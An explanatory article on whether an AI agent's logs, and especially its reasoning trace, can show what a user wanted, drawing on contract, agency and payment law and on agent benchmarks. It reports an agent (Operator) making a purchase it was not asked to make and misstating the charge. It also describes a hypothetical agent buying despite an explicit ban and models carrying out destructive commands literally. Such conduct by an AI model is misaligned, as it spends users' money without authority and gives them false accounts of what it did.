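# Can an AI agent's logged reasoning serve as evidence of what its user wanted?

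## What is in dispute, and what records does an agent leave?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to act for a user, for example by searching shops, placing orders, sending messages or editing files. The software that runs the agent usually keeps a log of each run, which includes the conversation, the actions and often some version of the model's written reasoning about what to do. Users sometimes say afterwards that they never asked for what the agent did. The log then becomes evidence, and the reasoning can look like the best evidence in it because it often restates the user's request and gives a reason for each step.

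Aashis Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, describes a hypothetical case in Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), a reprint from The Conversation. A user asks an agent to look for a shirt under $30 and adds, "do not buy it". The agent orders one anyway. When the user disputes the charge, three companies check their records. The retailer has an order placed through the user's account, the payment service has a charge, and the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy.

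All three records can be accurate because of how the agent gets access to the retailer's site. Many websites use OAuth, a standard way to let an application act in someone's account without the password. The user approves access once, and from then on the application presents an access token, which the site accepts as proof of permission. The token can still work at the checkout weeks later, but it doesn't include the user's instructions for that day's task. Newer payment protocols are designed to send the user's limits along with the order. Without that information, the retailer can prove that the agent had access, the provider can prove that the user ruled out a purchase, and the payment service can prove that money moved. To settle the dispute, somebody has to combine these facts and show whether this agent, acting for this person, stayed within this task. Luitel points out that even this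 can fail, since the payment service may file the customer under a different label and the retailer may recognise the provider without being able to tell which agent placed the order.

Banks and shops see little of what a user told an agent to do. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026), a report from a banking conference, notes that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. Aaron Painter, who runs the identity-checking company Nametag, says in Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* that after one login, a shop has no reason to think anyone but the customer is ordering. On 25 November 2026, the e-commerce company Shopify announced more evidence for merchants who contest chargebacks on agents' orders, in which the cardholder's bank reverses a card payment after a complaint, according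 to PYMNTS's *Shopify Gives Merchants Proof to Fight Agentic Order Chargebacks* (2026). In the US Senate, Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026, would generally require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. As Luitel reads the bill, it would not expressly require records that link up from one company to the next.

The shirt example is imaginary, but Geoffrey Fowler described a similar experience in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025). Fowler asked Operator, an early agent from OpenAI, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered", and gave an address. Fowler also supplied logins for grocery delivery services, which let Operator use the payment cards saved there. One site had a $20 minimum order, and Fowler told Operator that it could add more eggs to check the final price. Operator instead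 switched to Instacart and bought a dozen. Fowler learned of the purchase from a card alert. The charge was $31.43, made up of $13.19 for the eggs plus fees and a tip, but Operator reported a total of $19.68. OpenAI said that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, under which it should ask before buying. Fowler could reconstruct much of what Operator had done, but could not determine why it had done it.

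### Five questions in one complaint

A user who says "I never asked for that" may be disputing what they said, what they meant, what they authorised, how the agent understood the request, or what the agent did. Each of these needs its own evidence, and a record that is excellent evidence of one may be useless for another.

What the user said is a question of which words they used, when, and in what order. In the shirt case, the words clearly forbid the purchase. The egg case is less clear. Nobody told Operator not to buy, and a careless reader could take "I can have delivered", followed by an address, as an order. Fowler meant it as a request for research. Even a complete transcript would leave room to argue about what Fowler meant, because people who give instructions rely on the listener to fill in what they leave out.

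Authorisation concerns what a user permitted, which can be more than they wanted. The shirt buyer's token, for example, allowed purchases that the buyer did not want. American law may hold the user to the wider permission. According to *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a note to clients from the law firm Goodwin, federal rules on electronic transfers from consumer accounts presume that a transfer was authorised if the consumer handed over credentials so that an agent could make payments, even if the agent went beyond what the consumer intended.

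A user may also want something that the rules don't permit. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented teaching case in which a firm's agent emails documents. The firm's policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment beforehand, through the authorisation server, the system that issues permissions. One day the agent sends a file to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, under the account of a user named Alvarez, and the mail gateway has a record of the delivery. The authorisation server has no permission that covers the email, so the email broke the policy, provided the server's own log is complete. Alvarez may well have wanted to send it, and the confirmation is some evidence of that, though it doesn't count as permission under the firm's policy. Zhao judges only whether the email broke the policy,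 and the worksheet for the case lists what Alvarez understood or intended as something that can't be established.

What the agent did is often the easiest of the five to check from outside. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. For example, an agent may finish with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

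The remaining question is how the agent understood the request, which outside records can't show. Suppose three agents each order the shirt. The first has lost the words "do not buy it" during a long conversation. The second still has those words but presses the wrong button. The third has them too, but buys the shirt anyway because it is about to sell out. The retailer receives the same order from all three, but an engineer would fix each agent differently, and someone deciding whether the provider was at fault might judge them differently. Only the log's record of what happened inside the agent might show which case occurred.

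Specialists blur these questions too. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey of how to control what agents may do, recommends that logs include a field called "invocation intent". It explains the field as the task, prompt or instruction, which connects the action to a purpose that a human approved. The field would therefore record what the user said, although its name refers to what the user meant and the explanation adds what the user authorised.

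### The layers of a log

A language model by itself only produces text. The harness is the software that runs the model, carries out its tool calls and usually writes the log. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a loop that starts when the model produces a structured request, such as a search for shirts under $30. The application's code runs the search, or Anthropic's servers do for some tools. The result is added to the conversation as input for the model's next request, and the loop continues until the model stops requesting tools.

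The harness stores the log entries, so an entry's author is usually not the program that stored it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether outsiders can check such logs, therefore sorts entries by author: the agent's own words, tool output that the harness filed, and anything from a party outside the harness. The table applies the same idea to the layers of a typical log.

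| Layer | Who composes it | What it could bear on |
|---|---|---|
| User messages | The user | What the user said; less directly, what the user meant and authorised |
| Standing instructions and stored preferences | The user, the company that deploys the agent, or the agent | What the user authorised and meant |
| Reasoning trace | The model | How the agent understood the request |
| Reasoning summary | Often another model | How the agent understood the request, at one remove |
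| Tool calls | The model | What the agent tried to do |
| Tool outputs | The program or outside service that handled the call | What the agent did |
| Agent's report | The model | What the agent did and how it understood the request, by its own account |

A message labeled "user" in a raw log can contain text that the user didn't write. In the loop that Anthropic describes, the application returns tool results to the model inside a message of the "user" type, so an entry with that label may contain only text from a shop's web page. Anyone who reads a raw log as evidence of what the user said has to check whether each such entry came from the user or from a tool.

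Standing instructions apply to every task until someone changes them. The company that deploys the agent may write one ("ask before any purchase"), and so may the user, for instance by setting a spending cap on a settings page. The model may also write stored preferences itself. Anthropic lists a tool for managing memory that works like its other tools, in that the model writes a note and the application stores it. A note that the user likes fast delivery might be the model's paraphrase of a passing remark from months ago. It would then be fair evidence of how the agent understood the user, but only second-hand evidence of what the user said.

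The reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes for itself before it answers or acts. Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, says that Claude models use it to restate the request, try approaches, check intermediate results and drop the ones that fail. In the shirt example, one would look there for a sign that the agent had registered the ban on buying. But a developer who builds an agent on Claude never receives this text. On request, the developer gets a summary written by a different model. On the newest models, the default is an empty field, together with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning that the developer's software passes back on later calls. OpenAI's developer guide says that its interface does not return the reasoning text either, though developers can store and resend encrypted reasoning items. A company that runs a model on its own machines can keep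 the raw trace. In a dispute, "the agent's reasoning" may therefore mean the model's own text, another model's summary of it, or an empty field.

Even a full raw trace would be limited as evidence of what the user wanted, because the model learns of the user's wishes only through the other layers (the messages and the stored instructions and notes). If the trace contains "the user wants the shirt delivered by Friday", that is the model's interpretation of those layers at the time. It can support a claim about how the agent understood the request, provided that it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the action. But it is only one interpretation of what the user meant, and a judge can read the original words directly.

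Tool calls and their outputs are the parts of the log most closely connected to events outside the agent. The model writes the call, including details such as the item, the price limit and the delivery address. The output comes from the program that handled the call, and if it includes an order number, an investigator can look that up at the retailer. Investigators need to examine the call and the output separately, because a call shows only an attempt, which may have failed.

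The agent's report is what the agent tells the user, during or after the task, about what it did and why. Operator's figure of $19.68 for the eggs was part of its report, and only the outside records showed that the figure was wrong. Some Claude models also report progress in short updates between tool calls, and Anthropic's interface delivers these in the same kind of block as the reasoning summary. A sentence in that block may therefore be an update rather than a summary of the model's reasoning.

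Proposals for better logs tend to leave out the reasoning layer. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), on agents that run with little supervision, proposes an action record that connects the original request, the scope of permission, the relevant policy, the tool call, the data touched and the time, along with any validation or escalation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives a longer list that includes the tool outputs and the chain of delegation from one agent to another. Neither list includes the reasoning trace. Such records would help establish what the user said and authorised and what the agent did, but the three shirt-buying agents would still be hard to tell apart.

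### What a court would ask of the log

When a party offers a log in court, authentication means showing that the log is what the party says it is, for example that the file is the log of a particular run on a particular afternoon. Admissibility is whether the court may consider the log. Weight is how far the court should believe it, and a judge can admit a log but give it hardly any weight.

Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove that its content is true. Suppose the shirt agent's report contains the sentence "You approved this purchase." If the provider offers the sentence to prove that the user approved, the provider is relying on its truth, and the sentence may be hearsay. That also depends on the difficult question of whether a machine can make a "statement" within the meaning of the rule. If the provider offers the sentence only to show what appeared on the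 user's screen before the order went through, it can be evidence of that even if it is false.

Dai and colleagues use "hearsay" more loosely, for any record backed only by its writer's word. A log can be hearsay in their sense and still be admitted in court. For example, a shop's order book comes from the shop alone, but hearsay rules admit routine business records if they meet stated conditions.

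## What counts in law as what the user wanted?

Courts rarely need to find out what a person privately wanted. Most rules for disputed purchases depend on things other people could observe, such as what someone wrote, who had their card, and whether they kept the goods. A user may therefore have to pay for something they never wanted, even if everyone involved believes them.

In contract law, judges ask what a reasonable person in the other party's position would have taken the words and conduct to mean. The standard American teaching case is *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), from Virginia. Zehmer used the back of a restaurant bill to write an agreement to sell Lucy a farm for $50,000, and he and his wife signed it. Zehmer later said that he had been drinking and that he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because nothing Zehmer said or did in front of Lucy showed that he was joking.

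The result of this test depends on which words the other party received. In the shirt case, the shop never saw the words "do not buy it", so it could reasonably treat the order as real. The agent's provider did receive those words, and no reasonable reader would take them as permission to buy. So the user could lose against the shop but win against the provider.

As an exception, most American states let a party escape a contract made by mistake if the mistake was serious, the party hadn't taken on the risk of it, and the other side knew of it or had reason to know. A grocer might have reason to suspect a mistake in an order for 400 dozen eggs from a household account, but not in an order for one dozen.

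The objective test is harder to apply when the user said nothing. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight that meets every condition the user set but leaves only one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition. A judge would have to decide what a reasonable listener would have understood without being told, and any thoughts the user actually had about connection times would matter little.

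### Actual and apparent authority

Agency law covers people and companies that act for someone else, called the principal. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the common law that American judges often follow, distinguishes actual authority from apparent authority. An agent in law has actual authority if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done towards it, that the principal wants it to take the action. Actual authority can also be implied, for example when the principal gives someone a job that normally involves certain purchases. An agent has apparent authority if an outsider reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the agent has authority.

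In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a federal appeals court held a company responsible for fuel card charges because the pilot who made them had apparent authority. Towers had given the card to the chief pilot of its leased jet. According to Towers, he could use it only for the company's own flights, but he charged about $89,000 for charter flights, and Towers refused to pay. The court reasoned that giving someone a card leads fuel sellers to believe that person may use it. The limit didn't affect the sellers because they didn't know about it.

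The *Restatement* does not treat software as an agent in law, even though an AI agent with a saved card looks much like the pilot. A comment in it describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, and says that a malfunction has the same legal consequences as that of any other instrument. A user could still argue that the company running the AI agent is an agent in law and went beyond its authority. The company's understanding of the user's instructions would then matter, and the reasoning trace might be some evidence of it.

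### Contracts that programs make

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model statute that nearly every American state has adopted, already deals with part of this problem. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew about or reviewed what they did, and an electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. The drafters' official comment calls an electronic agent a tool of the person who uses it. It also says that AI might one day let such programs act autonomously, and leaves it to judges to adapt the definition if that happens. Wilson Sonsini's *Agentic Payments Playbook*, a law firm's guide for developers, lists the Act among the laws that may let a shop or bank attribute an AI agent's actions to its user.

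Section 10 lets individuals undo some electronic mistakes. Suppose a shopper types 11 instead of 1 on a shop's automated site, and the site offers no chance to correct the number. The shopper can cancel the effect of the error by telling the shop promptly, following reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not using or benefiting from them. The parties can't remove this right by agreement.

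Section 10 fits poorly when the user's own agent makes the mistake. It protects an individual who errs while dealing with another person's electronic agent, but the shirt buyer made no error and never dealt with the shop. A user who mistyped an instruction might argue that the AI agent belongs to its provider, so the section covers the error. But the order the user wants to undo is with the shop, which did nothing to cause the problem. Where section 10 gives no right to cancel, the ordinary law of mistake applies, and what the other side knew becomes relevant again.

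It isn't obvious how to answer that question when both sides are programs, as Singapore's Court of Appeal had to do in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it with its own program. In April 2017, after an oversight by Quoine's staff, that program lost its market data and stopped placing orders, so the exchange had almost no prices. The exchange's software then began closing out some other traders' positions by buying the currency ether for them from B2C2. B2C2's trading program had a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

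Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake that B2C2 knew about. No human at B2C2 knew of the trades when they happened, so the majority looked at what the programmer knew, from the time the program was written until the contracts were made. It asked whether the programmer had set the price knowing that only a mistaken buyer would accept it, and intending to exploit that mistake. The programmer had chosen the price as a precaution for a thin market, so the plea of mistake failed and Quoine was in breach of contract. Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have allowed the trades to be undone because any reasonable trader who learned of them would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

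The majority's approach relied on the programs being deterministic, meaning they always gave the same output for the same input and did only what a person had set them to do. The approach is much harder to apply to a language model. Nobody at the provider chooses what an agent will pay for a particular shirt, and the user may not have thought about it either. If an agent's trace contains "this price is probably an error, so order before the shop corrects it", it is possible that no human had that thought.

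In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, held the airline liable for what its chatbot told a customer. After a grandmother's death in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that Moffatt could fly first and claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page of the site, which the chatbot linked to, ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the website, found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

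This small-claims decision is useful for the evidence it relied on, although it binds no other court and the chatbot bought nothing. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's words, and the tribunal needed to know what a customer would reasonably have understood from them, not why the software had produced them. If a shopping agent promises to ask before buying and then buys without asking, the user could rely on the promise in the same way.

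### Disputed payments

A user who complains to a bank usually relies on payment law, and in the United States the rules depend on the kind of card. Regulation E covers debit card payments and other electronic transfers from consumer accounts. It defines a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave the means of access, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised.

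This applies even when the other person disobeys. Under the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, a consumer who lets a family member or co-worker make transfers is "fully liable" if that person exceeds the authority given. Telling the agent "do not buy it" doesn't help, because the consumer has to notify the bank that the other person's authority is withdrawn altogether.

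The commentary's examples involve humans, and the regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation. This creates some doubt about AI agents, but the consumer may lose either way. If the agent is only a tool, the consumer arguably used it to start the transfer, so no other person was involved. If the relevant person is the company that runs the agent, the consumer gave that company access.

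A consumer might be able to argue fraud, since the commentary counts a transfer as unauthorised if the person who started it got the means of access by fraud. The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) asks whether a provider could have tricked a consumer into handing over payment details by implying that its agent would never buy 260 of anything. The firm also expects consumers to have trouble showing that they received no benefit, and someone who keeps the shirt has clearly received one.

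Under the statute, as GovInfo publishes it, the bank has the burden of proving in any lawsuit over the consumer's liability that the transfer was authorised. It can do that by proving that the consumer handed over the login and never withdrew permission, so it doesn't need the conversation with the agent or the agent's reasoning.

Regulation Z covers credit cards and gives the consumer more grounds to dispute a charge. Under CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* and its commentary, one kind of billing error is a charge by someone without "actual, implied, or apparent authority" to use the card. State law decides who has such authority, and the fuel-card case shows that apparent authority can cover purchases the cardholder had forbidden. Another kind is a charge for goods that the consumer did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. This includes the wrong goods or the wrong quantity,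 but not complaints about the quality of goods the consumer accepted.

The commentary suggests that a card issuer investigating an unauthorised-use claim might compare the purchase with the consumer's past spending, check where the goods went, compare signatures, request documents, or ask what the consumer knows about the person who made the purchase. Almost all of this is outside evidence. The issuer can ask for a signed statement, but can't require the consumer to make it under penalty of perjury. It must finish within two billing cycles, and no later than 90 days. After that it can't take back a credit it has given, even if new evidence shows that the consumer was wrong. A log found in the fourth month may therefore be too late.

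Business payments and wire transfers depend even less on what the customer wanted. As Goodwin explains, state law lets a bank and a customer agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, the customer is generally bound by a payment order even if nobody authorised it.

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it in the agreed form. If the payer denies consenting, Article 72 requires the payment provider to prove that the payment was authenticated, accurately recorded and free of technical faults. A record that the card or login was used is "not necessarily" enough to prove that the payer authorised the payment. The provider must also produce evidence to support any claim that the payer committed fraud or was grossly negligent, such as by giving a login to an AI agent.

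Article 55 of the European Commission's 2023 proposal for a Payment Services Regulation, which is meant to replace this part of PSD2, keeps the rule in nearly the same words. Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on the regulation in November 2025, so the final numbering and wording may differ.

The European rule makes it harder for a bank to win a dispute using only its access records. Consent still depends on whether the user approved the payment in the form the parties agreed on beforehand, not on what the user privately wanted. A user who approved a payment on their phone but misread the amount has probably consented to it.

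### Who should bear the loss?

American banks are writing contracts that make customers responsible for transactions by their delegates, including AI agents. The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) said that transactions by a customer's delegates count as authorised, "including those you did not want or intend". The bank then revised the agreement with effect from 24 November. Its notice to customers, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), says that the bank may treat requests through an outside AI tool as if the customer had made them. Faisal's *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (2026) quotes firmer wording from the new section, which deems the customer to have authorised an agent's transactions "without further verification". Faisal also reports that customers must keep evidence that they have withdrawn an agent's access.

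These terms are subject to federal law, which doesn't let consumers sign away their Regulation E rights. That may not help the shirt buyer much, because the regulation already gives that buyer little protection. It could matter more if a criminal hijacked the agent with hidden instructions on a web page. The bank's terms would put that loss on the customer, but the customer could argue that the criminal had obtained access by fraud.

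JPMorgan, Citi and Bank of America have similarly warned customers that they could be liable for agents' mistakes, according to Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026). Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that Citi doesn't let outside agents log in to customer accounts or make transactions there. Bank of America is limiting agents' access while it works out who is liable for payments that an agent authorises, and it wants a human to approve money leaving an account.

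Goodwin considers disputes between users and their banks largely settled in the banks' favour. That describes the present rules fairly well, but some officials are uneasy about it. PYMNTS reported that an enforcement attorney from New York told the Clearing House conference in November 2026 that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. In December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) said that regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies on AI agents are unfair.

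The attorney's proposal would put the cost on the company best able to fix the agent. It would also make the user's exact instructions far more important, because someone would have to decide in each case whether the agent had exceeded them. The banks' rule is easier to apply, since a bank only has to show that the customer gave the agent access.

When a card issuer credits a consumer under Regulation Z, Goodwin notes, the merchant usually pays, and a consumer who merely dislikes the agent's choice has a reason to describe it as a delivery problem. PayPal, which protects sellers against some of these claims, tells them that it "does not assess AI intent or behavior". It looks at outcomes, such as whether the payment was authorised and whether the item arrived. Proof of delivery can settle, without reference to the agent, whether the item arrived, but it can't settle whether the user authorised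 the payment.

### Recorded orders in securities trading

Stockbrokers have long faced clients who deny giving an order, and European law requires a record for such cases. Article 16(7) of MiFID II, the EU's main directive on investment services, requires firms to record telephone calls and electronic communications about client orders. The duty covers conversations meant to lead to a trade, even if no trade followed. Firms can use written minutes for orders given face to face. They must keep the records for five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks, and give clients a copy on request. According to the directive's preamble, the recordings should provide evidence of the terms of client orders and of whether the trades matched them. They also help regulators detect market abuse.

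Detailed rules under the directive list what the notes of a meeting must contain, including the date, the place, who was there, and the price, volume and type of order. The list does not include the broker's view of what the client wanted. If a client says "sell half" and the broker sells everything, the recording settles what the client ordered, and the broker's sincere belief that the client wanted to sell everything is a weak defence. The nearest equivalent to these records in an AI agent's log is the user's messages, together with any confirmation the user saw.

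### Where the agent's reasoning is relevant

The agent's reasoning has little or no bearing on most of these tests. The shop never sees it, so it can't affect what the shop could reasonably believe about an order or the agent's authority. It also can't change whether a debit-card holder handed over a login, or whether a bank followed an agreed security procedure. In a European payment dispute, the logged reasoning might help show what the user had agreed to if the original messages were missing.

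Actual authority is different because its definition includes the agent's own belief. Suppose a court treated the provider as a legal agent and accepted the trace as evidence of what the provider's system understood. A trace containing "the user has ruled out a purchase, but stock is low" would then count heavily against the provider. One containing "the user wants me to order this" would only partly help the provider, because the belief must also be reasonable, which the judge would decide from the user's words.

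The logged reasoning is likely to matter most when a user brings a claim against the provider. Goodwin expects such disputes to depend on the facts, including "what the agent understood". The reasoning's relevance still depends on the type of claim. If the provider promised that its agent would never buy without asking, an unapproved purchase breaks that promise whatever the reason. If the user claims that the provider was careless, the cause of the purchase matters, as it did for the three agents that each ordered the shirt.

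A shop might also want to use the trace as evidence. If an agent bought a $900 coat for $9 and its reasoning described the price as an obvious error, the shop could offer that text to show that the buyer's side knew of the mistake. The *Quoine* majority looked for a human who had known, and in this case there might not be one. A court would have to decide whether a sentence in a trace can count as the user's knowledge when the user never read it.

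## How well does the conversation show what the user meant?

The user's own messages are the most direct evidence of what the user wanted, because the user wrote them before any dispute began. They also suit the objective test that courts apply. But people rarely write down everything they care about. Someone who types "book me a hotel in Lisbon" probably has a price in mind, or at least a price they would find too high, and may care about the neighbourhood and about paying in advance.

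Researchers call a request like this underspecified, meaning it leaves open choices the user cares about. *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for agents, distinguishes missing information from ambiguous information. The Lisbon request is missing a price limit. "Somewhere central" would be ambiguous, because it could mean the old town or anywhere near a metro station.

*Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of agents that write software, describes real requests as frequently underspecified. The exact rate is hard to determine, partly because experimenters often make requests vague on purpose. Omissions may depend on the task. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), simulated users with different habits left out details mostly when they wanted information, and less often when they wanted the agent to do something.

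### Wishes that change during a task

A user's wishes can also change during the conversation. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) treats the user's intent as a set of goals that the user edits by adding, deleting or replacing them. Suppose a user asks for two nights at a hotel in Lisbon's old town, then writes "make it three nights". The second message replaces one goal and leaves the others in place, so an agent that books two nights has followed a goal that no longer applies. The researchers know the correct final set because they wrote the edits themselves. In a real dispute, someone has to work out the edits from the messages, and the parties may disagree about whether "the airport might be easier" was an instruction or just a thought.

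*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) found that models were less accurate when the user reconsidered a request than when the original request stood throughout. Average accuracy was 5.55 percentage points lower when the user revised the request, and 8.06 points lower when the user considered a change but kept the original. The rejected idea stays in the transcript, where an agent can act on it by mistake. A party to a dispute could also quote it without the message that rejected it, so an adjudicator needs the whole exchange in its original order.

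An investigator could use a test from *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026). When an agent fails after a change of goal, the researchers check whether its result would have satisfied the old goal. A two-night booking in the example above would have, which suggests that the agent missed the change but was otherwise competent. The test can't show whether the agent misread the later message or no longer had it in its working text.

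During a longer task, the user's needs may change without any message recording the change. *Long-term Task-oriented Agent* (2026) simulates users who ask an agent to watch for something, such as a chair, and add new requirements when the agent reports a result. If the agent had permission to buy without reporting back first, the log would contain only the original request. Stored preferences may also fail to match what the user wants now. A note that the user prefers to stay in the old town might have been right for last year's holiday but wrong for this year's trip with an early flight. Such a note is better evidence if the log shows when it was written, who wrote it and whether the user could see it.

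### Do agents ask?

When a user's request leaves something out, the agent can ask about it, and the answer becomes part of the evidence. In *PersonaCUABench*, only two models asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of cases on information tasks: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%). Many of the questions were poor. Of the 609 questions from all models, 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, 53% were about something the user had already stated, and the rest were unrelated to any requirement.

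The results were better when users said they wanted to be consulted. On tasks that involved an action, agents asked a question in 78% of cases where the user had asked to review the work first, usually to get confirmation, compared with 16% where the user had told them to go ahead. A sentence like "show me before you pay" therefore changes what agents do, and if an agent pays anyway, the sentence is strong evidence that the user wanted to be asked first.

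How often an agent asks clarifying questions also depends on who it thinks the user is. *LHAW* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 underspecified tasks and varied the description of the user. The model asked an average of 0.99 questions per attempt when the missing detail was critical and the user was a "Supervisor", but only 0.22 when the detail was harmless and the user was an "Executive". So a log without questions doesn't show that the request was clear, because the agent may have noticed the gap and decided not to bother a busy person.

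The agent may not have noticed that the instruction was ambiguous. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act, describes five cases in which the instruction depended on a verb with several practical meanings, such as "finalize". In all five, no model pointed out the ambiguity to the user. In two cases involving destructive verbs, models took the most literal meaning and carried it out.

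When a request leaves something out, some agents state an assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) counts this separately from asking a question and from showing no awareness of the gap. In a dispute, it matters a great deal when the agent stated the assumption. If it writes "I'll assume you want the cheapest room" before booking and the user lets it continue, the user's silence is some evidence of agreement. If the statement first appears in the report after the booking, it is only evidence of how the agent understood the request.

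Asking the user a question doesn't always lead to a better result. *AM-Bench* estimates that if agents received the information they asked for, their success rate on tasks with an unclear goal would rise by 15.3 points. The answers would mostly help agents finish the work, and would do much less to keep them within limits the user had set. The estimated gain was 17.4 points larger for missing goals than for ambiguous ones, perhaps because a gap is easier to notice than a word with two meanings. In *PersonaCUABench*, four models did better in runs where they asked a question than in runs of the same task where they didn't, but five did worse. *Asking What Matters* found that performance often levelled off or fell as the number of questions grew.

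The answers can be unreliable as well. In *PersonaCUABench*, 78% of the simulated users' answers added details that weren't in the task they had been given, and 9% contradicted it. Runs with a contradictory answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others. Real people may behave differently, but they too can make up a preference when asked for one. An answer is good evidence of what the user told the agent at that moment, but weaker evidence of what they had in mind when they made the request.

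### Do readers of the same transcript agree?

If the words in a transcript were clear, different readers should agree on what the user wanted. The studies below come close to testing this, but they asked about related matters rather than the user's goal itself. They report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

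For *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two researchers read 300 real chatbot conversations and labelled each user's task as completed, partly completed or not completed. They agreed 62% of the time, with a kappa of 0.25. Most of the disagreement came from conversations with no concrete task, such as when the user wrote "Hi" and the chatbot offered to help. The researchers differed, in effect, over whether there was any goal to complete. That problem should be smaller when a user has asked for something specific, such as a particular hotel.

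Agreement was higher in *Agent-Initiated Interaction in Phone UI Automation* (2025). Two people went through 200 recorded phone tasks and marked the steps where an agent would need to consult the user. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.64. Each also wrote the message the agent should send, and wherever both thought a message was necessary, the two messages meant the same thing. People may therefore find it harder to agree on whether an instruction has a gap than on what the gap is.

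Readers also have trouble spotting misunderstandings after the fact. In *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog* (2025), three people read 60 technical-support chats and marked where the speakers had misunderstood each other. Their agreement was modest, though the two who agreed most still did better than any language model in the study.

### Asking a language model what the words mean

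Some American judges have used language models to help interpret disputed wording. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) mentions Judge Kevin Newsom, who asked ChatGPT about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in an insurance case. In *Generative Interpretation*, Arbel and Hoffman (2024) proposed using models more widely to estimate what the parties to a contract meant. They argued this would be cheaper than the usual work with dictionaries and precedents, and easier for others to check.

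Arbel and Hoffman discuss a prenuptial agreement that set Jennie Famiglio's payment by how long the couple had been married when either spouse filed "a" petition for divorce. She filed after seven years, dropped the case, and filed again after ten. The first filing entitled her to $2.7 million and the second to $4.2 million. A Florida court based her payment on the first. Arbel and Hoffman gave the facts to an OpenAI model, and the probabilities it assigned to the next word of its answer strongly favoured "second". They presented this as a check on the court's confidence, but warned that a leading question can steer a model. In another case they therefore tried 20 wordings of the question, ten times each.

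Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, repeated the Famiglio test on a later version of the model. The original version had given odds of more than 100 to 1 for "second", but the later version gave odds of more than 2 to 1 for "first". The odds also depended on how the model's own sentence began. "First" was twice as likely as "second" in "the ___ filing", while "second" was five times as likely as "first" in "the date of the ___ filing". When they turned the question into multiple choice, the model nearly always picked option A, regardless of what that option said. Their deeper objection is that even a perfectly stable answer might not measure what the people concerned would have understood.

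In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested both objections on a larger scale. They took 138 insurance disputes that earlier researchers had put to 1,338 people and gave them to 15 models in nine wordings. The models' answers were at best moderately correlated with people's. Small changes in wording, such as replacing "yes or no" with "no or yes", could produce very different conclusions, so a party to a dispute could try wordings until one gave the desired answer.

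Defenders reply in part that the studies overstate the problem. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the sensitivity in such studies comes from how researchers score the answers. That argument doesn't invalidate the insurance results, because Purushothama and colleagues compared their scoring with answers they read by hand and found it more robust. Another reply is that rewording rarely changes the verdict in some disputes. The legal scholar Jonathan Choi had given models 2,000 rewordings of each of five disputes. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, calculate from his results that GPT-4.1's verdict flipped in at most 3% of rewordings for two disputes and in 2–9% for a third. For the other two, it was sometimes close to a coin toss. A model may therefore be less consistent on the questions people are most likely to fight over than on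 easy ones.

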